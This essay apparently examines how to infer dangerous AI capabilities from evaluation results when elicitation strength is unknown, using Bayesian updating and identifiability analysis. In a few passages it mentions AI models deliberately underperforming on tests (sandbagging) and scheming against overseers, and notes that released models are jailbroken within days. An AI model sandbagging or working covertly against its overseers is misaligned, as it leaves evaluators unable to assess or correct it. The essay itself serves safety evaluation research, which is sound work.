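# Estimating dangerous AI capabilities when the strength of elicitation is uncertain

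## What an evaluation result can and cannot say about capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or carrying out AI research on its own. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on its member companies' practices, describes three common approaches. A developer can compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe enough. It can test for a "bottleneck" skill, such as wet-laboratory technique, that attackers need to cause severe harm and currently lack. It can also simulate a long stretch of an attack by having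 novices work through a harmless stand-in for the real procedure, some with the model's help and some without, and measuring the difference in their performance.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links safeguards and release to specific dangerous capabilities, and they use tests to decide whether a model has them. *The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, which works on such tests with developers and governments, describes how this applied to OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" or lower after mitigations. It rated o1-preview medium for weapons-related risk and for persuasion, so it could deploy the model. The EU AI Act also relies on evaluated capabilities when it classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have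 to delay a product for months while it builds safeguards, whereas a developer that misses the capability releases the product without those safeguards.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model into four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, try to get the model to do them, and, if it can, trigger a response such as withholding release. If it can't, everyone proceeds as though the model lacked the dangerous capability, though this inference is mostly left unstated. Whether it is reasonable depends on how hard, and how well, the evaluators tried to get the model to do the tasks.

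### Elicitation

Evaluators use the word elicitation for whatever people do to a trained model to draw out what it can do. This includes prompts that encourage it to plan, tools such as a command line or web access, sampling several answers and keeping the best, further training on relevant examples (fine-tuning), and scaffolds, which are programs that let the model work in many steps and react to results. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also includes set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research estimating that the gain from elicitation is about the same as the gain from multiplying training compute by five to twenty. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

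A failed run may therefore be only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Sometimes the agent's code cuts off the task instructions before they reach the model, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR calls these failures "spurious" because a small repair removes them and they don't reflect the model's underlying ability. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR tells evaluators to repair spurious failures or count those runs as successes, and to count real failures as failures once an honest effort to fix them has not worked.

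This is sensible advice, but whether a failure has "no obvious fix" depends on what the evaluators know as much as on the model. METR allows that a real failure may come from crude tooling that would take a lot of labour to improve. It also said it had not confirmed its categories by experiment, and called its recommendations "reasoned guesses".

### Two unknowns behind one score

Let θ (theta) be a model's capability, defined as the success rate it would reach on a task under full elicitation within a stated budget. Let e be the detection rate, the share of θ, from 0 to 1, that a particular elicitation procedure reveals. An attempt under that procedure then succeeds with probability θ × e.

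Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of cyber tasks. It may be a weak model that the evaluators elicited perfectly (θ = 0.2, e = 1) or a strong model that they elicited badly (θ = 0.8, e = 0.25), since θ × e is 0.2 in both cases. Intermediate combinations, such as θ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, give the same result. A longer test with the same set-up would give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but it would not help distinguish between these possibilities.

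*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about harmful outputs. A different elicitation procedure or scoring rule changes the harm rate without changing the model, though people write as though the rate were a property of the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is a claim about a testing configuration. Such claims are common. In the paper's audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

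### Updating when the detection rate is known

If e were known, failures would be easy to interpret. Take the simplest version, where the capability is either present (θ = 1) or absent (θ = 0), and suppose that before any testing an evaluator gives it a 10% chance of being present. That 10% is the prior. The posterior is the probability that the evaluator should hold after taking the results into account, and Bayes' theorem supplies it. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

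posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent. A ratio of 1 does not change the estimated probability that the capability is present, and a ratio near 0 almost rules it out.

Suppose the procedure has a detection rate of 0.2 and five independent attempts all fail. If the capability is present, each attempt had a 0.8 chance of failing, so the chance of five failures is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If it is absent, five failures were certain, so the likelihood ratio is 0.33 divided by 1, or 0.33. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.33 gives odds of 0.036, and converting back (odds divided by one plus odds) gives a posterior of 3.5%, about a third of the prior.

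Kaur gives a general formula for the likelihood ratio of a null result. If all n attempts fail, the ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ, where q₁ is the procedure's success rate on a model that has the capability and q₀ is its success rate on a model that lacks it. If a model without the capability can never succeed, q₀ is 0 and q₁ is e, so the ratio simplifies to (1 − e)ⁿ.

### What changes when it is unknown

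The calculation assumed a detection rate of 0.2. If the detection rate were 0.02, the same five failures would have a likelihood ratio of 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, and the posterior would be 9.1%, barely below the prior. So the evaluator's conclusion depends on the detection rate, which the evaluator cannot determine from the five failures.

The estimated probability that a model has a capability can fall slowly as attempts to elicit it fail. Suppose an evaluator starts at 10% and thinks that, if the capability is present, the procedure's chance of eliciting it on each attempt is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.02. Averaged over the two cases, the likelihood of five failures is 0.62, which lowers the probability of the capability to 6.4%. The failures are also evidence about the procedure. If the capability is present, they raise the probability that the evaluator is using the weak procedure from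 50% to 73%, which makes the next failure even less informative.

Repeated failures with one method may never establish that a model lacks a capability. The method might be unable to reveal the capability however often evaluators repeat it, for example because the task needs a tool they never supplied. Further failures with that method cannot rule this out, so the probability that the model has the capability levels off above zero.

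Belief can also settle on a wrong value. If an evaluator assumes a detection rate of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.02, then after fifty failed attempts they will compute a posterior probability of about 1.6 in a million that the model has the capability. The correct detection rate would give 3.9%. More testing makes the error worse, because each additional failure adds unjustified confidence. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes perfect elicitation on the cyber tasks will grow steadily surer that θ is 0.2, even if it is 0.8, and will not be able to detect the mistake from the scores.

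### Why a success and a failure differ

The measured success rate is θ × e, where θ is the model's capability and e is the fraction of it that the elicitation reveals. Because e cannot exceed 1, the success rate is a lower bound on θ. A model that solves 20% of the tasks has a capability of at least 0.2 on those tasks, sampling error aside, however weak the elicitation was. An upper bound requires assuming a minimum for e. For example, if the elicitation reveals at least half of the capability, θ is at most 0.4. If no attempt succeeds and e could be zero, θ could have any value from 0 to 1.

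In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a demonstration proves a model can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't prove a limit because nobody has a principled method for telling whether the elicitation was optimal. Better scaffolding has produced large jumps from an unchanged model, in one case from 5% to 71% on a set of software vulnerabilities. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (October 2026) calls it "a commonplace" that tests bound capability only from below, and names under-elicitation as the usual explanation.

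A success can also be misleading, because the model may have memorised a solution or the scorer may be faulty. If there is a one in a thousand chance that an attempt registers as a success when the model lacks the capability, then with the earlier 10% prior and a detection rate of 0.2, one success has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.001, or 200. It raises the probability that the model has the capability to 96%. One failure has a ratio of about 0.8 and lowers the probability to 8.2%. Evaluators can also check the transcript of a success for signs of copying. However, the lower bound that a success places on capability applies only to the tasks in the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real-world tasks do not come from a standardised set, and that performance on them could be much higher.

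Failed trials can be evidence that a model lacks a capability. Kaur comes close to denying this for the hypothesis that a model is incapable under any elicitation, putting the likelihood ratio of a null result at about 1 regardless of the number of trials. That is right for a procedure that would almost never elicit the capability, but too strong for one with a known detection rate of 0.2, where five failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.33. Apollo Research concedes in a footnote that absence of evidence is, technically, some evidence of absence. The evaluator needs an assumption about e, and the serious disagreement is over when anyone can justify one.

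Evaluations have the best prospects for misuse by people, because evaluators only have to elicit more from the model than attackers would, not find its limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if the evaluators can fine-tune the model and test a version without safety training while the public cannot. They doubt that current evaluations achieve it, and the advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum similarly holds that elicitation should match what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve with their resources. Because a state and a hobbyist can elicit different capabilities from the same model, the definition of θ has to include a budget.

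Developers do not always justify the assumption that their elicitation matches a real attacker's efforts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' published policies, scored one framework 50% on this point. The framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as its methods, but gave no empirical reason to expect such a match.

When the concern is harm a model might do on its own, evaluators have no attacker to outperform. The model might use abilities that they never found, or it might have deliberately underperformed on the test (sandbagging). Google DeepMind has used evaluations to argue that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth needed for scheming, which means working covertly against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case based on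 the gap between what the tests observe, which is behaviour on particular tasks, and what DeepMind claims, which is that a capability is absent. The reviewers draw on experience in safety-critical industries to argue that black-box behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment decision.

### The evals gap

Apollo Research uses the term "evals gap" for the distance between the evaluations that safety decisions require and the evaluations that exist. In November 2024, it argued that some frameworks call for tests nobody has built yet, and that existing tests only spot-check a risk domain, leaving most threat scenarios untested. It also argued that a good suite can take a small research team months, and that more capable models need more tests and more complicated ones. Open Philanthropy, which funds research in the field, likewise judged capability evaluations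 "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

Elicitation is the part of the argument that bears on θ and e. Apollo Research admits that evaluators have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and cannot put an upper bound on a model's capabilities through evaluations. It compares them to a developer testing a model for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests. The developer tests extensively and presumably concludes that the model is hard to jailbreak, but in almost all the releases Apollo Research considered, users jailbroke the model within hours or days. Similarly, a few evaluators with limited time have to predict what the public will later get a model to do.

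Apollo Research believes that money, people and time can close the gap. That seems right for missing tests and thin coverage, but it is less clear for elicitation. Running more test suites with the same elicitation procedure, whose strength is unknown, would yield more values of θ × e without separating θ from e.

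## Writing a joint model and checking what it can identify

More scores of the same kind will not separate capability from elicitation. A joint model can help an evaluator work out which results would, before anyone runs a test. The model is a formula that gives the probability of each possible result for a given capability θ and elicitation strength e. If two different pairs of θ and e give the same probabilities for all possible results, no number of those results can distinguish the pairs.

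### Whose best performance?

The model needs a definite θ, and "full elicitation within a stated budget" leaves a good deal open. A fuller version is:

θ = the highest success rate that any method in a set M can reach at a cost of at most B

M might contain only prompts sent through a public interface, or it might include fine-tuning on stolen weights. B might be a weekend and $500, or a year of a professional team's time. The same model has a different θ for each choice of M and B.

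The choice also determines whether e can exceed 1. Suppose θ describes attackers who can only prompt the model, and the best they could achieve is 10%. If an evaluator fine-tunes the model and gets 20%, e is 2 and the score is no longer a lower bound on what those attackers can do. A developer worried about missing a danger may not mind this overestimate. But the formulas below require e to be at most 1, so M has to include whatever the evaluator did.

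Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes of elicitation that call for different versions of θ. In "human-bounding" elicitation, a red team stands in for people who might prompt, scaffold or fine-tune the model to do harm. Whether the team is good enough depends mostly on how its labour and skill compare with theirs. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled. The same team could not stand in for everyone who works on open models. θ can also rise without any change to the model's weights as fine-tuning and scaffolding methods improve, so Redwood suggests repeating the evaluation as conditions change.

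"Generalization-bounding" elicitation is about what the model itself might do in deployment, where some input could trigger dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. There is no attacker's budget to match, so M becomes the range of situations the model will meet, and B the time and computing power it will have in them. Redwood also uses "capability" differently, to mean an upper bound on the score a model will reach in a given deployment. This bound is a ceiling on θ, and it holds only if the elicitation was strong enough.

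### An average, a trait or a response to difficulty

Evaluators also disagree about what kind of quantity capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every reported score rests on a theory of capability, which evaluators usually leave unstated. Most benchmarks follow classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages zero. In this theory, a model's capability is its average performance over the questions.

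Item response theory, which also comes from educational testing, treats ability as a hidden trait. Each question has its own difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. Questions can also differ in how well they distinguish strong from weak test-takers, so two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail different questions.

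Both theories assume that errors are random. Jo and Wilson object that a language model's performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. They add a term for each:

score = θ + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

If these effects vary across evaluations, they confound the estimate of θ. Jo and Wilson assume that phrasing effects average to zero over all natural ways of asking a question. They say that without this assumption the hidden trait is unidentifiable, because the phrasing term can absorb it.

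The assumption is reasonable for incidental differences in wording but wrong for elicitation, because poor elicitation lowers performance below θ and nothing raises it above θ. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, and one works 60% of the time while the other 19 never work. The average success rate is 3%, but an attacker who finds the good prompt and keeps using it succeeds 60% of the time, so θ must be at least 60%.

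In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of glass, and reject both average scores and most hidden-trait models as ways to measure it. An engineer measures fragility by finding the force at which the glass breaks, rather than by counting the knocks it has survived. In the same way, an evaluator should vary what a task demands, such as the number of steps in a cyberattack, and record how the success rate falls. This could help with behaviour that no ethical test would elicit, since evaluators could vary the same demands in harmless tasks and extrapolate to dangerous ones. Voudouris and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features make a task hard for a language model.

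An earlier paper, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023), shows how this can work for one system at a time. It analysed 68 agents from a competition to reach a reward in a simulated arena, using 69 tasks that varied the reward's size, distance and position. Failure on a distant reward points to weak navigation and failure on a small one to weak vision, so the model could estimate both abilities for each agent from that agent's own pattern of failures. Item response theory needs a population of test-takers, and its ability estimates can change when a new system joins the comparison, which is awkward in a field where new systems arrive constantly.

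The task-demand account seems the best fit for θ, because it treats capability as a curve over difficulty rather than a single number. Voudouris and colleagues list tool availability and time for deliberation among the conditions that can shape behaviour, so under this account elicitation is one more condition to vary. The evaluator still wants to know the success rate under the strongest elicitation, for which there may be no data.

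### Three models of an attempt

In the present-or-absent model, an attempt succeeds with probability e if θ is 1 and never succeeds if θ is 0. If the capability is absent, every attempt fails whatever the value of e. Every attempt also fails if the capability is present but e is 0. One genuine success shows that the capability is present, and the long-run success rate then equals e. The two unknowns are therefore confounded only when every attempt fails, which is also the result that developers most often cite as reassurance.

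Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, a family of educational models with nearly the same form. In these models, a student may slip on a skill they have mastered or guess correctly on one they haven't. The detection rate is one minus the slip probability, and the guess probability corresponds to the chance of a false success.

The earlier cyber example used the product model, in which θ can take any value from 0 to 1 and an attempt succeeds with probability p = θ × e. Multiplying θ by some number and dividing e by the same number leaves p unchanged, as long as neither θ nor e ends up above 1.

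The additive model works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39, and 80% has +1.39. The model is:

log-odds of success = ability + elicitation − difficulty

In this model, an evaluator can add 1 to ability and subtract 1 from elicitation, or add 1 to both ability and difficulty, without changing any prediction. If 0 stands for full elicitation and weaker procedures have negative values, then ability minus difficulty equals the log-odds of θ. Even with this convention, a measured success rate of 20% shows only that the log-odds of θ are at least −1.39.

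*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports this problem in a capability model fitted to one agent at a time. If each agent has its own free intercept, a constant added to all its log-odds, the data cannot identify the agent's overall level of capability, though they still show which of its abilities are relatively strong or weak. In experiments on synthetic data, giving all the agents a shared intercept raised the correlation between estimated and true overall levels from 0.12 to 0.98. The estimated levels are only relative to the other agents in the set.

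*Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses an item response model that splits a coding agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold. To check the split, the paper used a benchmark whose creators had run every language model with the same scaffold. The abilities estimated from those runs correlated at 0.974 with the language-model abilities estimated from all 112 combinations of model and scaffold. The paper suggests that the correlation may be so high because each of the 38 language models appeared with only about three scaffolds. Adding a constant to every ability would also leave the correlation unchanged, so the check supports only the estimated spacing between models. If even the best available scaffold were poor, every model could be more capable than it looked, and the check would not detect this.

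The product and additive models make different predictions about weak elicitation. Suppose a model with a θ of 0.8 scores only 20% under a weak procedure. In the product model, e is 0.25, so on the same task a model with a θ of 0.4 would score 10% and a model with a θ of 0.99 would score 25%. In the additive model, the procedure divides the odds of success by 16, so the same two models would score 4% and 86%.

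Whether an additive or a product form is more realistic depends on what the elicitation lacks. Burden and colleagues multiply abilities when neither can make up for the other, as with navigation and eyesight, and add them when one can compensate. A strong model can often make up for a vague prompt, so the additive form suits prompting. The product form is better for something like a missing network connection, which no amount of ability can make up for. An evaluation with both problems may need both terms.

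### Structural and practical identifiability

*Identifiability of structural characteristics* (San Martín, 2018) gives the standard definition, under which a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always imply different probability distributions for the data. When this condition fails, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. The failure comes from the model and the kind of data, so a larger sample will not fix it.

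Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, refines the definition by asking how much prior probability falls on parameter values that share their predictions with some other value. A model is fully identified if no such values exist, "essentially identified" if they exist but have zero prior probability, and non-identified if their prior probability is positive. In the product model, only the pair θ = 1 and e = 1, where every attempt succeeds, has unique predictions. Every other pair shares its predictions with at least one other, so the product model is about as far from identified as a model can be.

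The present-or-absent model is also non-identified, because e has no effect if the capability is absent. An evaluator who is certain that e is above zero could still conclude from an unlimited run of failures that the capability is absent. That conclusion does not follow if the evaluator allows a blind-spot probability w, the chance that the method could never reveal the capability. The evaluator cannot use the failures to test w.

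*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about behavioural tests of alignment, and argues that more data from the same regime does not by itself remove the problem. It adds that an agent that adapts to the evaluation helps determine what the evaluators can observe, so the limitation is not external, as it would be in an ordinary experiment.

In practical non-identifiability, enough data would determine a parameter's value, but the available data fall far short. This can cause as much trouble as structural non-identifiability. Suppose an evaluator is sure that e is above zero, and its true value is 0.001. A model with the capability would still fail 1,000 attempts in a row 37% of the time.

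Gustafson gives an example from epidemiology. Researchers want to estimate the share of a population exposed to a hazard, using two imperfect tests with unknown error rates. With one population there are five unknowns, but the results supply only three independent proportions. Dividing the population into two groups with different exposure rates gives six unknowns and six independent proportions, which makes the model identifiable if each test has the same error rates in both groups. Even then, if the true rate is 30% overall and the groups differ by 10 percentage points, the typical error in the estimated rate is about 12 percentage points with 2,000 people.

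Some quantities fall between these cases. They are partially identified, which means that even unlimited data would only narrow them to a range. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) analyses an HIV survey of 787 people, in which 52 results were positive, 699 were negative and 36 were missing. If all the missing results were negative, 6.6% of the sample had HIV, and if all were positive, 11.2% did. A larger survey with the same share of missing results would leave the same gap, though a health department could plan with a range that narrow. The capability θ is also partially identified, but its range is much wider, running from 0.2 to 1 when p is 0.2.

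### The product model with unlimited data

A Bayesian evaluator can assign probabilities across that range and calculate the posterior exactly. Suppose the evaluator starts with no view about either unknown and treats θ and e as independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The joint prior density is then 1 everywhere on the unit square.

Now describe each point by θ and p instead of θ and e. Since e = p/θ, a small change in p corresponds, at a fixed θ, to a change in e that is 1/θ times as large. The density has to grow by the same factor:

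f(θ, p) = 1/θ, for θ between p and 1

Adding this up over all values of θ from p to 1 gives ln(1/p), the prior density of p. Dividing one by the other gives the prior density of θ for a known p:

f(θ given p) = 1 / (θ × ln(1/p)), for θ between p and 1

The posterior after any set of results is proportional to three factors:

(likelihood of the results given p) × f(p) × f(θ given p)

The likelihood depends on p but not on θ, so test results can change the evaluator's beliefs about p but not f(θ given p). As attempts accumulate, the evaluator's beliefs about p concentrate around the true success rate. If that rate is 0.2, the density of θ approaches 1/(1.61 × θ) between 0.2 and 1, where 1.61 approximates ln 5.

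This limiting posterior has a mean of 0.8/1.61, or about 0.50, almost the same as the mean before any testing. The probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is ln 2/ln 5, or about 0.43, down from 0.50 before testing. A 90% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.92. After 20 successes in 100 attempts, the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is already about 0.43, and a further million attempts would leave it there.

The evaluator has learned that θ is at least 0.2. Gustafson calls this indirect learning, because the results inform p, and p limits the values that θ can take. Within the remaining range, however, the density is five times as high at 0.2 as at 1. That slope comes from the uniform prior for e, not from the results. A given range of p covers a wider range of e when θ is small, and the uniform prior gives a wider range more probability.

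The probability of a strong capability falls slowly as the success rate falls. For a long-run success rate p below 0.5, the chance that θ exceeds 0.5 is ln 2/ln(1/p). That chance is 10% if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and 5% if it succeeds once in a million. These figures would be far too high for an evaluator with good reason to think the elicitation was strong, because the uniform prior doesn't include that information.

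### Checking a model before trusting it

The product model is simple enough to solve by hand. For larger models there are four checks, best done in order.

The evaluator should first reparametrise the model, rewriting it in terms of the quantities that determine the probabilities of the results. Gustafson calls such a version "transparent" because it separates the parameters the data can inform from the rest. In the product model, the data can inform p but not θ. In the exposure study, counting is enough to reveal the problem, since three proportions cannot determine five unknowns. Even when there are no more unknowns than independent proportions, the evaluator still has to look for changes that cancel out, such as the matched shifts in ability and difficulty.

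Comparing the posterior with the prior is quicker but easier to misread. In *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, Cademartori (2023) calls a parameter weakly identified if the data reduce its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by less than a chosen amount. In the product model, unlimited attempts with a success rate of 0.2 reduce the entropy of θ by 0.47 bits. Learning whether θ is above or below 0.5 would reduce it by 1 bit.

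Comparing a parameter's prior with its posterior is not a conclusive test of whether the data identify it. The posterior can shift through indirect learning even when the data don't identify the parameter, and it can stay close to the prior simply because the prior was right. Cademartori also finds that adding parameters tends to weaken identification, which is a reason to repeat the comparison whenever the model grows.

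Refitting the model under a second prior shows more directly how much the answer depends on the evaluator's choice of prior. The table gives results for three priors on e, assuming unlimited data, a success rate of 0.2 and a uniform prior on θ.

| Prior for e | Mean of θ | Probability that θ exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation more likely (density 2e) | 0.40 | 25% |
| All values equally likely | 0.50 | 43% |
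| Weak elicitation more likely (density 2 − 2e) | 0.59 | 61% |

None of these priors is extreme, yet the last probability is more than double the first. Evaluators who held these priors would never agree, however many runs they shared. If θ were identified, the probabilities in the rows would converge as the number of runs grew.

The profile likelihood doesn't require a prior for e. For each value of θ, the evaluator finds the e that makes the observed results most probable and records that probability. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the curve is flat from θ = 0.2 to θ = 1, because for every θ in that range some e gives p = 0.2. The curve falls below θ = 0.2, and at θ = 0.1 the results are only about 1% as probable as at the maximum. The data therefore support a lower bound on θ but can't distinguish between values from 0.2 to 1.

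In *Recognizing Structural Nonidentifiability*, Schmidt, Emelko and Thompson (2020) studied a problem similar to the null-result problem, using repeated tests that record only whether a microbe is present or absent. They proved algebraically that the data could not identify some of the parameters, then showed how profile likelihoods and Bayesian fits with uniform priors can help detect this. They found that a non-identifiable model can fit the data well and still give severely flawed predictions. In the product model, for example, pairs of parameter values that fit every score equally well give different predictions of what a better-equipped attacker would achieve. Schmidt and colleagues want researchers to check identifiability while still designing an experiment, and even as part of ethics approval.

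### Does non-identifiability trouble a Bayesian?

Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Given a prior and a likelihood, Bayes' theorem returns a posterior whether or not the likelihood separates the parameters. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) similarly notes that beliefs can change without identifiability, although some uncertainty will generally remain even with infinite data.

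Sergio Wechsler and two colleagues defended Lindley's position in 2013 with the example of a missing plane, which San Martín examines. The plane has crashed in one of several regions, and a search of one region fails to find it. The searched region becomes less probable and each of the others becomes more probable, although the search cannot distinguish between the unsearched regions.

A null result works in the same way. Suppose the capability has a 10% chance of being present and the method has a blind-spot probability of 20%. There are then three regions: the capability is present and the method could reveal it (8%), it is present but in the blind spot (2%), or it is absent (90%). Attempts can reveal the capability only in the first region. As failed attempts accumulate, the probability of that region shrinks towards zero, while the blind spot rises towards 2.2% and absence towards 97.8%.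 Absence remains 45 times as probable as the blind spot throughout.

San Martín concludes that Lindley was wrong. Every Bayesian model has a smallest set of quantities that fully determines the distribution of the data, and a researcher learns about the other parameters only by learning about those quantities. In the product model, that set is just p. For instance, the posterior mean of θ is the posterior average of (1 − p)/ln(1/p), which contains no information about θ beyond what p provides. San Martín credits Joseph Kadane with tracing the problem, in 1974, to the model of the data, and cites Dale Poirier's 1998 work on revising beliefs in non-identified models for the idea that part of the prior never changes.

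The two sides agree on the calculations but disagree about what a posterior for an unidentified parameter means. San Martín has the better case for anyone who publishes evaluation results. The 43% combines a measurement, p = 0.2, with an assumption about e that no score could contradict. A rational evaluator is entitled to hold that belief, as Lindley's defenders can say, but a regulator who reads "43%" in a report will probably take it as a test result. Schmidt and colleagues say more bluntly that in such cases the prior "effectively fabricates information".

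Evaluators need not restrict themselves to identified models. The usual way to gain identifiability is to simplify, and the obvious simplification here is to set e to 1. The model then identifies θ, but the result is the confident error described earlier for the cyber tasks. San Martín ends with a 1950 warning from Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl that a model should rest on prior knowledge and perhaps simplicity, and not on "the desire for identifiability". Assuming perfect elicitation just to make θ identifiable is a clear example of what they warned against.

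Gustafson's exposure study gives some evidence for keeping the non-identified model and adding a sensible prior, because the choice of prior affected the error in his simulations much more than identifiability did. He ran 200 simulations with 2,000 people each, in which the two groups' exposure rates differed by 7 percentage points. The identified model with uniform priors had a typical error of 6.4 points. The non-identified model had an error of only 1.9 points with a rough prior that both tests were good but imperfect, and 3.7 points with a different rough prior. Adding the better prior to the identified model reduced its error to 2.1 points.

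The prior has to be sensible, though. When Gustafson changed the tests' true error rates so that one test gave many more false positives than was likely under the first prior, the 80% intervals from the non-identified model contained the true exposure rate in only 4% of simulations. The identified model with uniform priors managed only 23%, but its estimates, unlike the non-identified model's, would converge on the truth as the sample grew. An evaluator's prior for e probably deserves less trust than an epidemiologist's prior for a medical test, since people have often checked medical tests against known cases.

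A compromise is to use a prior that gives some weight to an identifying assumption being exactly true and the rest to a model without it. Gustafson studies such priors in his 2020 paper. For a capability evaluation, the prior could give 50% probability to perfect elicitation and 50% to a model in which e can be anything from 0 to 1.

The scores cannot be used to test whether elicitation was perfect, but they still change the probability that it was, because the two halves of the prior imply different distributions for p. With θ uniform, that probability falls from 50% to 38% if the long-run success rate is 0.2, and rises to 82% if the rate is 0.8. Gustafson found the same effect in the HIV survey. He gave equal prior weight to the untestable assumption that results were missing at random, and the data raised its probability to 79%. He attributes such results to the detailed priors within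 each model, so an evaluator should not present such a shift as a finding about elicitation.

The evaluator can also report the identified set, which is the set of values that unlimited data would leave open. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) treats this set as a function of quantities that the data do identify, so beliefs about those quantities imply beliefs about the set. In the product model, the set runs from p to 1. After 20 successes in 100 attempts, and with a uniform prior for p, a 95% interval for the lower end is about 0.13 to 0.29. If the evaluator assumes only that e lies between 0 and 1, the upper end stays at 1. Any tighter conclusion, including every probability in the table above, depends on what the evaluator can justify assuming about the elicitation.

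## How much repeated failures lower the probability of a capability

In the present-or-absent model, how far a null result lowers the probability of a capability depends on what the evaluator assumes about the detection rate e. If the prior is 10% and 20 attempts with one method all fail, the posterior ranges from 0.13% to 3.6% under three defensible assumptions about e.

### A known detection rate

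For independent attempts with a known e, the likelihood ratio is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.2, 20 failures give a ratio of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115, which lowers the probability of the capability from the 10% prior to about 0.13%.

The odds that the model has the capability fall exponentially, because each failure cuts them by 20%. It takes 21 failures to cut the odds 100-fold and 31 to cut them 1,000-fold. But these figures hold only if the evaluator remains certain that e, the chance that an attempt elicits the capability if the model has it, is 0.2 however many failures there are. Few evaluators could justify that certainty.

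### An unknown detection rate

Now suppose that e is unknown but the same for every attempt. The likelihood ratio is then the average of (1 − e)ⁿ over the evaluator's prior for e. A convenient prior is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(a−1) × (1 − e)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying that density by (1 − e)ⁿ just replaces b with b + n, so the average is

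likelihood ratio = B(a, b + n) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the area under e^(a−1) × (1 − e)^(b−1) between 0 and 1. The same quantity can be written as a product with one factor for each attempt:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Each factor is the probability that the next attempt fails, given that the capability is present and all the earlier attempts failed. For a uniform prior, a and b are both 1, and the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the product of n factors is 1/(n + 1).

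Twenty failures therefore give a ratio of 1/21 and a posterior of 0.53%, about four times the figure for e = 0.2. A 100-fold reduction now takes 99 failed attempts, and a 1,000-fold reduction 999. The uniform prior requires this many even though it isn't pessimistic about the method. Its mean is 0.5, and if e were known to be 0.5, seven failures would be enough for a 100-fold reduction.

The odds that the capability is present fall slowly because each failure also lowers the evaluator's estimate of e, the probability that an attempt detects the capability if it is present. After 20 failures, this estimate is only 1/22, so the next failure reduces the odds by less than 5%. With a Beta(1, 4) prior, which has a mean of 0.2, n failures multiply the odds by 4/(n + 4). A 100-fold reduction then takes 396 failed attempts, compared with 21 when e is known to be 0.2.

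Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the result for the uniform prior to a 1932 paper by the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane. He compared a general law with an alternative in which every proportion of exceptions was equally likely, and found that n confirming cases favour the law by a factor of n + 1. In a capability evaluation, the law is that every attempt fails, and a genuine success is a counterexample. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives the same factor with a short integral and notes that a single counterexample reduces it to zero.

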